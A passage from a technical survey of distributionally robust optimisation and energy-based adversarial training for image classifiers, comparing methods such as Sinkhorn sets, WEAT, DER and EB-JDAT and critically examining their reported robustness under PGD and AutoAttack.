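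Stutz and colleagues found, using images of letters, that ordinary attacks mostly move images in directions where the data vary little, such as v. The more accurately a density describes the data, the more firmly the Kullback–Leibler ball around it excludes those attacks.

### Wasserstein sets and a certificate

The Wasserstein distance measures closeness by the cost of moving probability from place to place. With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, the two shifts in the example both cost 0.25, and the set can include images that the data distribution never produces. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used such sets to train classifiers. They also replaced the limit on the distance with a penalty γ, and the search for the worst distribution then splits into a separate problem for each training image x₀:

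φ(x₀) = max over x of [ L(θ, x, y) − γ‖x − x₀‖² ].

This is close to ordinary adversarial training, except that a penalty on distance replaces the fixed limit on the attacker. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes the mapping from each image to its worst version as a generator that turns samples of ordinary data into samples from the worst-case distribution.

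The penalty makes the attack easier to solve. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough to outweigh its curvature, the expression in brackets has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. PGD has no such guarantee for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues used smooth activation functions to keep the loss smooth, and training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

They also derived a certificate. For any set of test images xᵢ and any ρ,

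average of [ max of L(θ, x, yᵢ) over ‖x − xᵢ‖² ≤ ρ ] ≤ worst average loss within Wasserstein distance ρ ≤ γρ + average of φ(xᵢ).

The left side is the loss under a norm-ball attack of radius √ρ, so the certificate also covers attacks on single images. Its limit on the loss also limits the error rate, because a misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69. A certified average loss of 0.069 would guarantee about 90% accuracy under attack.

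The guarantee requires the true maximum φ, which is easy to find only when γ is large and the perturbations are therefore small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. A second version of the certificate covers new data from the same source, but adds an error term that Sinha and colleagues say may be too large for security-critical use.

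All the MNIST networks classified at least 99% of clean digits correctly. Under 15-step PGD attacks with small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, the new method did better than PGD training at a matching strength, but under large attacks it did worse than other adversarial training methods. This evidence is modest because the task is easy and the attacks were short.

Standard adversarial training belongs to the same family. In *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) use the version of the Wasserstein distance that measures the largest movement of any image instead of the average. The worst distribution within a given distance then moves every image to the worst point in its own norm ball, which is the point adversarial training tries to find.

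### Sinkhorn sets

The worst distribution in a Wasserstein set usually places each training image at one new point. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, considered this unrealistic for continuous data and proposed the Sinkhorn distance instead. For a pairing π of original and moved images, it is

min over π of [ average moving cost + ε · H(π) ],

where H(π) is the divergence of the pairing from a reference in which the moved image is independent of the original. The second term penalises sending an image to a single point, so the worst distribution spreads each image into a cloud.

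One of the three, Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, samples these clouds with Langevin dynamics. The cloud around a training image xᵢ has the density

exp( −[ ½‖x − xᵢ‖² − L(θ, x, yᵢ)/λ ] / ε ), up to a constant.

This is also an exponential tilt, but of a normal distribution centred on the photograph. When ε = 0 there is no noise, and the method reduces to that of Sinha and colleagues.

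Wang compared the two under ℓ2 PGD attacks. On MNIST, the Sinkhorn version was more accurate at every attack size, and on CIFAR-10 it was better with ε = 0.01. But with ε = 1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, which is chance level. Without the loss term, ε is the variance of the noise in each colour value, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation equal to the whole colour range if values run from 0 to 1.

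The energy in these clouds measures distance from a photograph, and no model has learned it from data. A learned density could enter through the reference, since the worst distribution cannot place probability where the reference has none. The 2021 paper suggests a uniform or Gaussian reference for continuous data. Replacing it with a density exp(−E(x))/Z would give the cloud around xᵢ the energy

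E(x) + [ ½‖x − xᵢ‖² − L(θ, x, yᵢ)/λ ] / ε.

The adversary would then face a penalty both for making an image implausible and for moving it far from the original, much like the attacker who must stay inside a norm ball and under an energy limit.

### Sets defined by a generator's training loss

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, define the ambiguity set by a generative model's own training loss. The adversary can change the weights θ of the generator as long as its reconstruction loss J on the original data stays below a limit ε. The classifier, with weights w, solves

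min over w of [ max over θ of the average loss on images from P_θ ], subject to J(θ, P₀) ≤ ε,

where P₀ is the data distribution and P_θ is the generator's. For diffusion models and variational autoencoders, they prove that

KL(P₀‖P_θ) ≤ J(θ, P₀) + R + C.

R measures how well the generator's starting noise matches what its training assumes, and C is a constant. Neither depends on θ.

The divergence here, KL(P₀‖P_θ), takes its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the exponential tilt. It is infinite only if the generator misses images that the data contain, so the generator can produce images outside the data distribution. This removes the support problem but also weakens the limit on implausible images. Suppose a generator draws from P₀ 90% of the time and produces arbitrary images otherwise. It gives any real image at least 0.9 times its probability under P₀, so the divergence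 is at most −log 0.9, or about 0.105. A bound on the divergence therefore does not by itself keep every generated image realistic, though the generator's architecture and the short fine-tuning probably help in practice.

The algorithm starts from a generator trained on the original data and repeats four steps:

1. Generate samples and compute the current classifier's loss on them.
2. Update the generator to produce high-loss samples more often, with a penalty of μ times its reconstruction loss. The update uses policy gradients, a technique from reinforcement learning that doesn't need to differentiate through the sampling.
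3. Increase μ if the reconstruction loss is above the limit, and decrease it otherwise.
4. After several such updates, generate a new dataset and train the classifier on it.

Wen and Yang prove that, under assumptions about the smoothness of the loss, the procedure approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the classifier bring no further improvement.

In the main experiment, a model trained on data from California predicts carbon emissions from electricity generation in other years and regions. The method had an average squared error of 0.0163, compared with 0.0450 for ordinary training and 0.0230 for the best competing method.

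For image classification, they trained on 4,096 MNIST digits and tested on MNIST and on USPS, a set of digits from the US Postal Service. They used both sets in their original form and corrupted with Gaussian noise, smooth cloud-like noise or masked patches. The table shows some of the results, in per cent. DRAGEN is an earlier method that applies a Wasserstein set to the codes of an autoencoder.

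| Training | MNIST | MNIST, Gaussian noise | MNIST, masked | USPS | USPS, masked | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative set | 85.31 | 83.13 | 62.10 | 71.81 | 50.58 | 71.52 |
| DRAGEN | 82.71 | 81.23 | 65.22 | 64.09 | 46.84 | 68.25 |
| Wasserstein set | 85.70 | 74.16 | 62.86 | 65.49 | 46.11 | 67.05 |
| Kullback–Leibler set | 86.92 | 70.26 | 59.62 | 63.87 | 45.38 | 65.28 |
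| Ordinary | 85.63 | 65.89 | 59.31 | 60.22 | 42.38 | 62.03 |

The new method has the best average and does especially well on USPS, whose handwriting differs from the training data. Accuracy on clean MNIST is low because the classifier had only eight hidden neurons and its input images were reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. Wen and Yang also shifted the codes of the training images slightly before decoding them, so some of the gain may come from that step and not from the ambiguity set.

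These experiments test distribution shift and random corruption, not adversarial attack. Wen and Yang call generating adversarial examples "fundamentally different" from their aim.

### Sets centred on a learned density

In October 2026, Brenner and Amin, in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model*, used the Kullback–Leibler ball in its original direction, but centred it on a learned density instead of on the recorded data. The adversary can then make costly events more likely even if they have never occurred, in proportion to the probability the model gives them. The worst distribution is the exponential tilt, with the cost of a decision in place of the classifier's loss. (An earlier planning method by Brenner, Khorramfar and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-Stage Adaptive Robust Optimization*, had searched a decoder's codes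 for a single worst event.)

Their model decodes random codes z, drawn from a standard normal distribution φ, into events G(z). Brenner and Amin show that tilting the codes is equivalent to tilting the events themselves, so the worst distribution over codes is proportional to

φ(z) · exp( cost(G(z))/λ ).

They sample many codes, weight them by this formula and fit a normal distribution to the weighted codes. New samples from the fitted distribution include far more of the rare, high-loss events, and importance weights correct for the change in sampling.

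In one test, a retailer orders five products after seeing only 16 periods of demand. When the shocks in the test period hit different products, ordinary optimisation cost 434% more than the best possible decision. Using a ball around the recorded data cost 435% more, because the optimal order usually depended on demand higher than any on record. A Wasserstein set reduced the excess to 92%. With the fitted sampling, two of the learned densities reduced it further, to 43% and 47%, while a normal distribution fitted directly to demand gave 158%. When the shocks instead became more extreme, and so less like the patterns the densities had learned, the Wasserstein set did better, with an excess of 39% against 52% for each of the two better densities.

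A second test involved planning power plants and transmission lines for Texas. With half a year of daily records, the learned density led to cheaper plans for an unusually extreme year than a transport-based method did, but its advantage shrank with more records. The transport-based method raised demand zone by zone to levels unlike those on real days.

Brenner and Amin acknowledge that the ball misses the true distribution if the model assigns zero probability to events that can happen. They choose the radius by experiment, without a statistical guarantee. The paper contains no classifier or adversarial attack.

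### Robust accuracy under attack

The strongest evidence that ambiguity sets improve robust accuracy comes from Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, who combined the two main kinds of set. Their adversary first reweights the training images and then moves them, at the total cost

min over η of [ D(η‖P) + C(η, Q) ],

where P is the training distribution, η the reweighted version and Q the final one. D is a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler, and C is the cost of moving images. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the training weight of each image is proportional to exp(loss/λ), where the loss is its worst value after the attack, minus the penalty for moving the image. Three images with such losses of 0, 1 and 3 would get 4%, 11% and 84% of the weight at λ = 1.

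Adding this reweighting to existing adversarial training methods improved results under AutoAttack by 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100, with little extra computation. But the set is centred on the training photographs, so the gain does not depend on a learned density.

Neither of the 2026 methods that use a learned model was tested against adversarial attacks in its published experiments. A set that contains only a decoder's images would probably give little protection against attacks inside a norm ball, since training on the worst such images gave almost none in Lin and colleagues' experiments. An energy-based model gives some probability to images outside a decoder's range, but a set around it large enough to include ordinary attacks might also include many meaningless images. In principle, the protection is easy to test, because a classifier trained on samples from the tilted density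 needs no special step at test time and AutoAttack could be run on it directly.

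## Energy-based weights and penalties in adversarial training, 2024–2026

Every classifier's logits define a marginal energy, so adversarial training can use this energy without a separate generative model. OmnAI Lab, a research group at Sapienza University of Rome, has proposed two ways to do this, both of which act only during training. One gives more weight to training images with high energy, and the other penalises large changes in energy under attack.

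### Which images get more weight

Standard adversarial training weights every image equally. Mirza and colleagues argued in 2024 that it should not, because low-energy images tend to cause overfitting and high-energy images contribute more to robustness. They trained a robust classifier on CIFAR-10, sorted the 50,000 training images by their energy under that classifier, and then trained new classifiers on subsets of the images. Removing the 6,500 correctly classified images with the highest energy reduced accuracy under PGD noticeably more than removing the 6,500 images with the lowest energy, which did little harm.

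Leaving out the 3,317 images that the first classifier got wrong did about as much harm as leaving out almost twice as many high-energy images. Mirza and colleagues concluded that energy matters rather than misclassification, since most misclassified images have high energy. The experiment only partly supports this conclusion, given the difference in the number of images removed.

Their method, Weighted Energy Adversarial Training (WEAT), multiplies the loss for each image by

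w(x) = 1 / log(1 + exp(|E(x)|)),

where E(x) is the marginal energy of the unattacked image. The energies of training images are nearly always negative. The weight is 1.44 at an energy of zero and close to 1/|E(x)| at strongly negative energies. According to the supplement by Mirza and colleagues, the misclassified images had an average energy of −4.34 and the correctly classified ones −7.80. The formula gives weights of 0.23 and 0.13 at these energies.

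Training treats the weight as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise the network could reduce its loss by adding the same number to every logit, which lowers the energy and the weight without changing any prediction. Because logits can shift this way, the weights are also somewhat arbitrary. In the three-class example, adding 3 to every logit reduces the image's weight from 0.44 to 0.19.

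WEAT builds on the TRADES loss and has two versions:

- WEAT-NAT: w(x) · [ L(x, y) + β · KL ]
- WEAT-ADV: w(x) · [ L(x*, y) + β · KL ]

KL is the divergence between the predictions for the original image x and the attacked image x*, and β is usually 6. WEAT-NAT is TRADES with weights added. WEAT-ADV also adds the weights, but computes the cross-entropy on the attacked image instead of the original.

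### What the weights gained

The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. MAIL-TRADES is an older weighting method based on the gap in probability between the correct class and the most probable wrong class. All networks are ResNet-18s, which are fairly small. The figures are averages over five training runs, except on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. For that dataset, Mirza and colleagues ran each of their own methods once and took the figures for standard training from another paper.

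| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 82.43 / 45.37 | 54.78 / 20.99 | 93.22 / 44.87 | 48.09 / 16.46 |
| TRADES | 82.91 / 49.46 | 56.31 / 24.29 | 89.09 / 48.13 | 49.15 / 17.24 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.63 / 49.42 | 56.30 / 24.24 | 89.65 / 47.48 | 48.72 / 17.03 |
| WEAT-NAT | 83.36 / 49.02 | 59.07 / 24.88 | 88.65 / 48.61 | 52.73 / 17.35 |
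| WEAT-ADV | 81.00 / 49.75 | 56.57 / 25.63 | 87.66 / 49.60 | 49.54 / 18.45 |

Under AutoAttack, WEAT-ADV beats TRADES by 0.29 points on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation between TRADES runs is 0.20. Its clean accuracy there is almost two points lower. On CIFAR-100 the gain is 1.34 points, far larger than the variation of about 0.16 between runs. On SVHN the gain is 1.47 points, but TRADES varies by 1.10 between runs. The 1.21-point gain on Tiny-ImageNet comes from a single run, so it is unclear how much of it is due to chance.

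Only part of the CIFAR-100 gain comes from the weights. With β = 6, training with the WEAT-ADV loss gave 24.59% without the weights and 25.43% with them. MART, a 2020 method that emphasises misclassified images, gave 23.63% with its own weights and loss. On Tiny-ImageNet, MART's published result is 17.79%, better than TRADES and 0.66 points below WEAT-ADV.

### A smaller loss or better weights?

A year later, in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, the same group (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) gave another possible explanation for the gains. They pointed out that weights below one shrink the whole loss but not weight decay, which pulls the network's parameters towards zero at every step. Weighting therefore makes weight decay relatively stronger, which affects robustness by itself.

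They removed this side effect by dividing the weighted loss by the sum of the weights, then retrained WEAT-ADV. On CIFAR-100 it scored 24.26% under AutoAttack, about the same as TRADES at 24.29%, but its clean accuracy was almost two points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet it scored 17.03%, compared with 16.90% for a new TRADES run. These were the two datasets on which the 2024 paper had claimed to beat the state of the art. The method kept a small advantage on CIFAR-10, at 49.85%, and a larger one on SVHN, where it scored 49.93% against 48.13%.

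### Two kinds of overfitting

The 2025 paper is mainly about two ways adversarial training goes wrong. In one, called robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. This occurs mostly in training with multi-step attacks such as PGD.

Catastrophic overfitting occurs mostly in single-step training, which saves time by using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

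x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

FGSM needs one gradient per image, while the usual PGD attack needs ten. A network trained with FGSM can learn to resist the attack's single large step but remain vulnerable to other perturbations within the same size limit. When this happens, accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly.

To track both problems, Mirza and colleagues used delta energy, the difference in marginal energy between an image and its attacked version:

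ΔE(x) = E(x) − E(x*).

It is positive when the attack lowers the energy. They define ΔE(x,y) in the same way for the joint energy of the correct class. Because cross-entropy is the joint energy minus the marginal energy, the attack raises the loss by exactly

L(x*, y) − L(x, y) = ΔE(x) − ΔE(x,y).

In both kinds of training, the average ΔE(x) stays near zero at first. It falls steeply below zero when robust overfitting begins, as the group had reported in 2024. When catastrophic overfitting begins, it rises sharply because the original images then have much higher energies than their attacked versions.

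Many of these attacked images are "abnormal adversarial examples", where the attack used in training lowered the loss it was supposed to raise. Earlier researchers had linked catastrophic overfitting to the number of such examples. Mirza and colleagues found that this number grew steadily even in a run that never collapsed. But just before a collapse, abnormal examples appeared at higher energies and with higher losses than before.

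Even these high-energy examples do not seem to cause the collapse. When Mirza and colleagues added Beadini and Masi's High-Energy PGD term to the single-step attack with a large enough coefficient, training produced high-loss abnormal examples but did not collapse. With a smaller coefficient, training collapsed even though it had produced far fewer abnormal examples beforehand. The team therefore treats the examples as a symptom of distorted decision boundaries.

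### The Delta Energy Regularizer

Their remedy, the Delta Energy Regularizer (DER), penalises large changes in either energy:

penalty = max( √(ΔE(x)² + ΔE(x,y)²) − γ, 0 ).

Training minimises the cross-entropy on attacked images plus β times this penalty. The threshold γ, usually 0.2, exempts small changes. In single-step training the penalty applies only to abnormal examples. In multi-step training it applies to all images, but only in the final epochs, preferably from the point where robust overfitting would begin.

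The two attacks in the three-class example had the same cross-entropy loss, 4.02, but DER penalizes them differently. Raising the wrong logit changed the marginal energy by 3.85 and left the joint energy unchanged, for a penalty of 3.65. Lowering the correct logit changed the marginal and joint energies by −1.84 and −5.69, for a penalty of about 5.78.

A small penalty also limits how much an attack can raise the loss, but only for the attacked images found in training. If the square root is at most r, the formula for the increase in loss gives a maximum of √2·r, or 0.28 at the threshold of 0.2. DER therefore resembles older methods that smooth the loss around each image. One of them, adversarial logit pairing from 2018, penalises the squared distance between the logits for x and x*. It compares the logits of every class, while DER compares only two numbers.

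### What the penalty prevents

The next table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 after single-step training. Training lasted 30 epochs on SVHN and 50 on the other datasets. RS-FGSM starts the attack from a random point, and N-FGSM adds stronger noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RS-FGSM with DER | 42.88 | 21.29 | 32.51 | 14.28 |
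| N-FGSM | 44.57 | 22.64 | 36.15 | 17.94 |
| N-FGSM with DER | 44.60 | 23.07 | 39.48 | 17.51 |

DER clearly prevents the collapse of RS-FGSM, but stronger noise also prevents it and gives better robustness on all four datasets. Adding DER to N-FGSM improves the result substantially only on SVHN.

The case for DER is stronger at larger perturbation limits, though Mirza and colleagues tested these with PGD, not AutoAttack. At 32/255 on CIFAR-100, N-FGSM's accuracy collapsed to 0% without DER and was 4.63% with it. On CIFAR-10 at the same limit, N-FGSM with DER kept 10.19%, which isn't useful robustness because a classifier that gives every image the same label would score 10%.

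For multi-step training, the table below compares DER with other penalties at 8/255, using the best checkpoint of each run. The WEAT-ADV figures use normalised weights.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 82.43 | 49.03 | 45.37 | 54.78 | 23.89 | 20.99 |
| Standard with DER | 82.01 | 55.02 | 47.67 | 53.93 | 30.47 | 24.50 |
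| Standard with logit pairing | 81.20 | 53.90 | 48.35 | 55.56 | 28.48 | 24.81 |
| TRADES | 82.91 | 52.65 | 49.46 | 56.31 | 28.53 | 24.29 |
| WEAT-ADV | 80.89 | 53.11 | 49.85 | 54.49 | 29.05 | 24.26 |

DER improves on standard adversarial training by 2.3 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and by 3.5 on CIFAR-100. These gains are well above the standard deviations between runs, which are below 0.4. DER also largely stops robust overfitting. Between the best checkpoint and the last, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 49.03% to 47.07% in standard adversarial training, and from 55.02% to 54.95% with DER. DER's improvement at the best checkpoint is larger than the decline in standard adversarial training, so preventing late overfitting can't explain all of it.

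Under PGD, DER has the best result in the table on both datasets. Under AutoAttack, logit pairing does slightly better than DER on both, and TRADES is 1.8 points ahead of DER on CIFAR-10. DER also trails TRADES on SVHN (47.31% against 48.13%) but leads it on Tiny-ImageNet (18.01% against 16.90%). On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, DER's clean accuracy is about 2.5 points below that of standard adversarial training.

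With 200 epochs of training and a stronger penalty, DER reached 26.29% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and still had 26.30% at the end of training. Mirza and colleagues compared this run with other methods for reducing overfitting, but not with TRADES trained for as long.

### Compared with more data and larger networks

More data and larger networks bring bigger gains than these energy methods. On CIFAR-10, the small TRADES network in the tables scores 49.46%, and the larger one on RobustBench scores 53.08%. One refinement of the TRADES divergence scores 57.09% with the ordinary training set and 67.73% with millions of generated images, a difference several times what either energy method adds to its baseline. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, and nobody seems to have reported whether DER or WEAT still helps a large network trained on generated images.

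Methods without an energy function can achieve similar or larger gains. Adversarial weight perturbation, which attacks the network's parameters as well as the images during training, scores 56.17% on RobustBench, three points above TRADES. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) adjusts its losses using a score for each image's background bias. This raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54.56%, from 52.99% with fixed weights.

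### Testing a defence that ends with training

The weights and the penalty are used only during training. The trained classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, and its gradients pass through one ordinary network. An attacker who knows the network's parameters therefore knows the whole defence, and AutoAttack can use exact gradients without special preparation. Tests of purifiers, by contrast, gave very different results depending on how the attacker computed the gradient.

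Accuracy under a weak attack can still overstate the robustness of such a classifier. MAIL-AT, which applies the MAIL weights to standard adversarial training, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.03% to 53.36% under PGD but lowered it from 45.37% to 42.60% under AutoAttack. MLCAT, which scales the loss, scored 56.90% under PGD and 28.12% under AutoAttack.

Mirza and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect by giving correctly classified images a fixed weight of 0.00001 and misclassified ones 0.1. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.89% to 31.91%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 20.99% to 17.00%. They believe that correctly classified images with almost no weight become easy to fool with targeted attacks, which AutoAttack includes but ordinary PGD does not.

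DER shows a milder form of this pattern. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy is 7.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a gap of 3.2 points for TRADES. This larger gap is a reason to try further targeted attacks with more restarts, though it doesn't invalidate the AutoAttack result. No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on either method or an independent replication of either. The closest thing to a replication is the group's own re-run of WEAT, in which two of its four gains disappeared.

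The group's next defence, ET3, lowers the classifier's energy at test time, which brings back the testing difficulties that WEAT and DER avoid. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), from a different group, also observes that clean and attacked images have nearly the same energies in robust classifiers. It makes a small energy difference part of the training objective for a network that both classifies and generates images.

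## Joint training for robustness and generation, 2020–2026

WEAT and DER use a classifier's energy during adversarial training, but neither adds a loss that trains the network to model images. Other researchers have combined adversarial and energy-based training in one network, which has to classify attacked images correctly and also generate new images. JEM had already shown that energy-based training alone gives little more than half as much robustness as adversarial training. Measuring what the energy term adds to adversarial training requires comparing two networks that differ only in that term, and few papers report such a comparison.

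### Early combinations

RATIO, which Augustin and colleagues proposed in 2020, attacks two kinds of image during training. One is an ordinary training image x with label y, and the other is an image u from outside the training classes, taken from a large collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. The loss is

max over ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε of L(z, y) + λ · max over ‖z − u‖₂ ≤ ε′ of L(z, uniform),

where the uniform loss is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, RATIO scored 73.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.4% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 it scored 45.6% against 43.2%. Attacking only the outside images, with no attacks on the CIFAR-10 images, still gave 52.3%. Augustin and colleagues think the extra images reduce overfitting, because both losses train the network to give a constant answer within a small ball.

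RATIO contains no density model. Its uniform loss on an outside image u is the average of E(u,k) over the classes k, minus E(u). Adding the same number to every logit leaves this loss unchanged, so the loss lowers the network's confidence on outside images without fixing their marginal energy. Outside images can therefore add some robustness without a density model, which matters when judging energy methods that also use them.

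JEAT, the 2021 method of Zhu and colleagues, does train a density. It makes an attacked image x* with a single step that raises the joint energy E(x,y), draws a Langevin sample x̂ and minimises

[ E(x*,y) − E(x*) ] + [ E(x*) − E(x̂) ].

The first bracket is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the second is JEM's generative loss with the attacked image in place of the real one. JEAT kept 30.55% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255, while JEM kept 6.11%. But JEAT's clean accuracy was only 85.16%, and Mądry's adversarially trained network keeps about 46% under PGD at the same limit. The single-step attack is one likely reason JEAT is less robust than Mądry's network. Another is that the two E(x*) terms cancel, so the loss raises the correct logit at the attacked image but doesn't lower the wrong ones there.

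Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, introduced Robust-JEM, which trains the classifier inside JEM++ on images from a 15-step attack and keeps the Langevin sampler for the generative part. Training became more stable, and FID improved from 48.25 to 41.17. They also claim better robustness but report no accuracy under attack to support it.

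Also in 2022, Xuwang Yin, Shiying Li and Gustavo Rohde replaced the Langevin sampler with PGD. Their network learned to tell real images from images from outside the dataset that PGD had moved towards low energy, much like the per-class detectors from 2019. Training was more stable than with Langevin sampling, but the model had no class labels and needed an explicit penalty on steep gradients.

### The energy gaps behind EB-JDAT

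In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Kaichao Jiang and colleagues compared the energies of real, attacked and generated CIFAR-10 images in several networks. In adversarially trained networks, the energies of real and attacked images almost completely overlapped, but generated images had different energies. In JEM and its successors, generated images were closer in energy to real ones, and attacked images were further away. The table gives the difference in energy between each image and its attacked version.

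| Training | Average difference | Variance | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 42.46% |
| Standard adversarial | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 0.31 | 66.12% |

(The last figure matches the AutoAttack result elsewhere in the paper, where accuracy under PGD is 68.76%.)

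Jiang and colleagues conclude that a smaller difference makes a network more robust. But their plots show the joint energy of the correct class, and the table presumably gives differences in the same quantity. An attack can raise the loss in two ways, one of which is to raise the joint energy, and this mostly fails against a network whose joint energy hardly changes. The pattern in the table is therefore close to restating that a network is robust, and does not explain why.

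### What EB-JDAT trains

EB-JDAT treats the real image x, the attacked image x̃ and the label y as three parts of one distribution, and splits its logarithm into

log p(x, x̃, y) = log p(y | x̃, x) + log p(x̃ | x) + log p(x).

The first term is the cross-entropy of adversarial training, and the last is JEM's generative term, with Langevin samples. The middle term is new. To train it, Jiang and colleagues solve

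min over θ of the average of [ max over x̃ of E(x̃) − E(x) ], with x̃ still looking natural.

The search for the attacked image x̃ starts from a perturbed copy of the original and takes five steps within an ℓ∞ limit. Each step raises the joint energy and reduces the LPIPS distance, the learned perceptual distance that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. The weight update then moves the energy of x̃ back towards that of the original.

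Jiang and colleagues justify the search by arguing that attacks push images into improbable, high-energy regions, but Beadini and Masi had found the opposite for the marginal energy of an ordinary classifier. The training does not depend on that argument, because the search raises joint energy directly, and Zhu and colleagues had shown that attacks that raise joint energy fool a classifier as well as ordinary attacks do.

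### How robust is EB-JDAT?

EB-JDAT can start from different joint models. The table compares two versions of EB-JDAT with three of the adversarial training methods in the paper, all under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. AWP is adversarial weight perturbation, and LAS-AWP adds a learned attack strategy to it. DHAT-CFA is a 2025 method that corrects for misleading backgrounds.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | AutoAttack | PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | AutoAttack | PGD |
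|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.67 | 51.90 | 57.21 | 57.94 | 28.90 | 33.75 |
| LAS-AWP | 87.74 | 55.52 | 60.16 | 64.89 | 30.77 | 36.36 |
| DHAT-CFA | 84.49 | 54.05 | 62.38 | 61.54 | 30.93 | 37.15 |
| EB-JDAT on JEM++ | 90.30 | 64.78 | 64.88 | 68.05 | 35.19 | 37.21 |
| EB-JDAT on SADA-JEM | 90.37 | 66.12 | 68.76 | 68.32 | 35.57 | 38.42 |

The paper's headline figure of 68.76% was measured under PGD. Under AutoAttack, the better version still leads LAS-AWP by 10.6 points on CIFAR-10 and DHAT-CFA by 4.6 on CIFAR-100. It trains without extra images, real or generated, although the perceptual distance relies on a pretrained network. Jiang and colleagues also list 63.35% for a network of the same design trained with a million generated images. The best network on RobustBench, which is much larger and used 300 million, scores 73.71%.

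Several details of the test make the lead less certain. The three adversarial training methods lose between 4.6 and 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack replaces PGD, but EB-JDAT on JEM++ loses only 0.1. The paper lists an untargeted version of APGD among AutoAttack's components, while the current standard version of AutoAttack uses a targeted one. Mirza and colleagues had seen networks withstand PGD but fail under AutoAttack, and they suspected that its targeted attacks were the cause. If the list is accurate, the EB-JDAT figures could be too high.

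FAB, another component of AutoAttack, left accuracy at 90.52%, no lower than on clean images, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 70.72%. FAB may have failed to run properly. Other checks suggest that the gradients are usable. Accuracy under APGD fell from 80.28% at a perturbation limit of 4/255 to 2.29% at 32/255, and increasing the iterations from 10 to 50 at 8/255 lowered it by less than one percentage point.

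Jiang and colleagues also tested EB-JDAT on attacked images transferred from another adversarially trained network, and its accuracy on them was 38% to 39%. The perturbation limit for these images was probably larger than 8/255. The same images reduced a TRADES network to about 22%, while direct attacks at 8/255 leave TRADES networks with around 50%, and a transferred attack should do less damage than a direct one. EB-JDAT's result would be alarming at 8/255 but unremarkable at 16/255, where APGD reduced its accuracy to 30.63%.

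The figures for joint models without adversarial training are harder to explain. In the same comparison, JEM++ keeps 41.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Mądry's network. SADA-JEM keeps 29.63%, but Yin and colleagues measured only 31.93% for it at ℓ2 0.5, an attack that most networks withstand much better. JEM's accuracy, for instance, is 40.5% at ℓ2 0.5 and 4.28% at ℓ∞ 8/255.

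A mix-up over the colour scale could have inflated the results. Korst and Asadulaev's version of JEM++ used values from −1 to 1, and on that scale a change of 8/255 is half as large as on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Such an error can't have affected the whole comparison, because the 4.28% for JEM fits the 6.11% that Zhu and colleagues measured with PGD. Running the standard AutoAttack on the trained networks, with the scale stated, would show whether the results were inflated.

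### Switching the energy terms off

Jiang and colleagues retrained the JEM++ version with some of its terms removed. These runs are the most direct evidence on whether energy adds robustness, because they all use the same network and tests.

| Terms used | Clean | AutoAttack | FID | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 88.95 | 62.96 | 173.53 | At epoch 41 |
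| Also the energy of attacked images | 89.84 | 64.69 | 42.57 | No |
| Also the energy of generated images | 90.37 | 64.61 | 39.67 | No |

With both energy terms off, the network scores 62.96%, which is 7.4 points more than LAS-AWP. Most of EB-JDAT's lead over other methods therefore comes from something other than the energy terms, such as the training recipe or the test itself. Jiang and colleagues call this run standard adversarial training, but that method doesn't normally reach 63% on CIFAR-10 without extra data, and it doesn't normally collapse.

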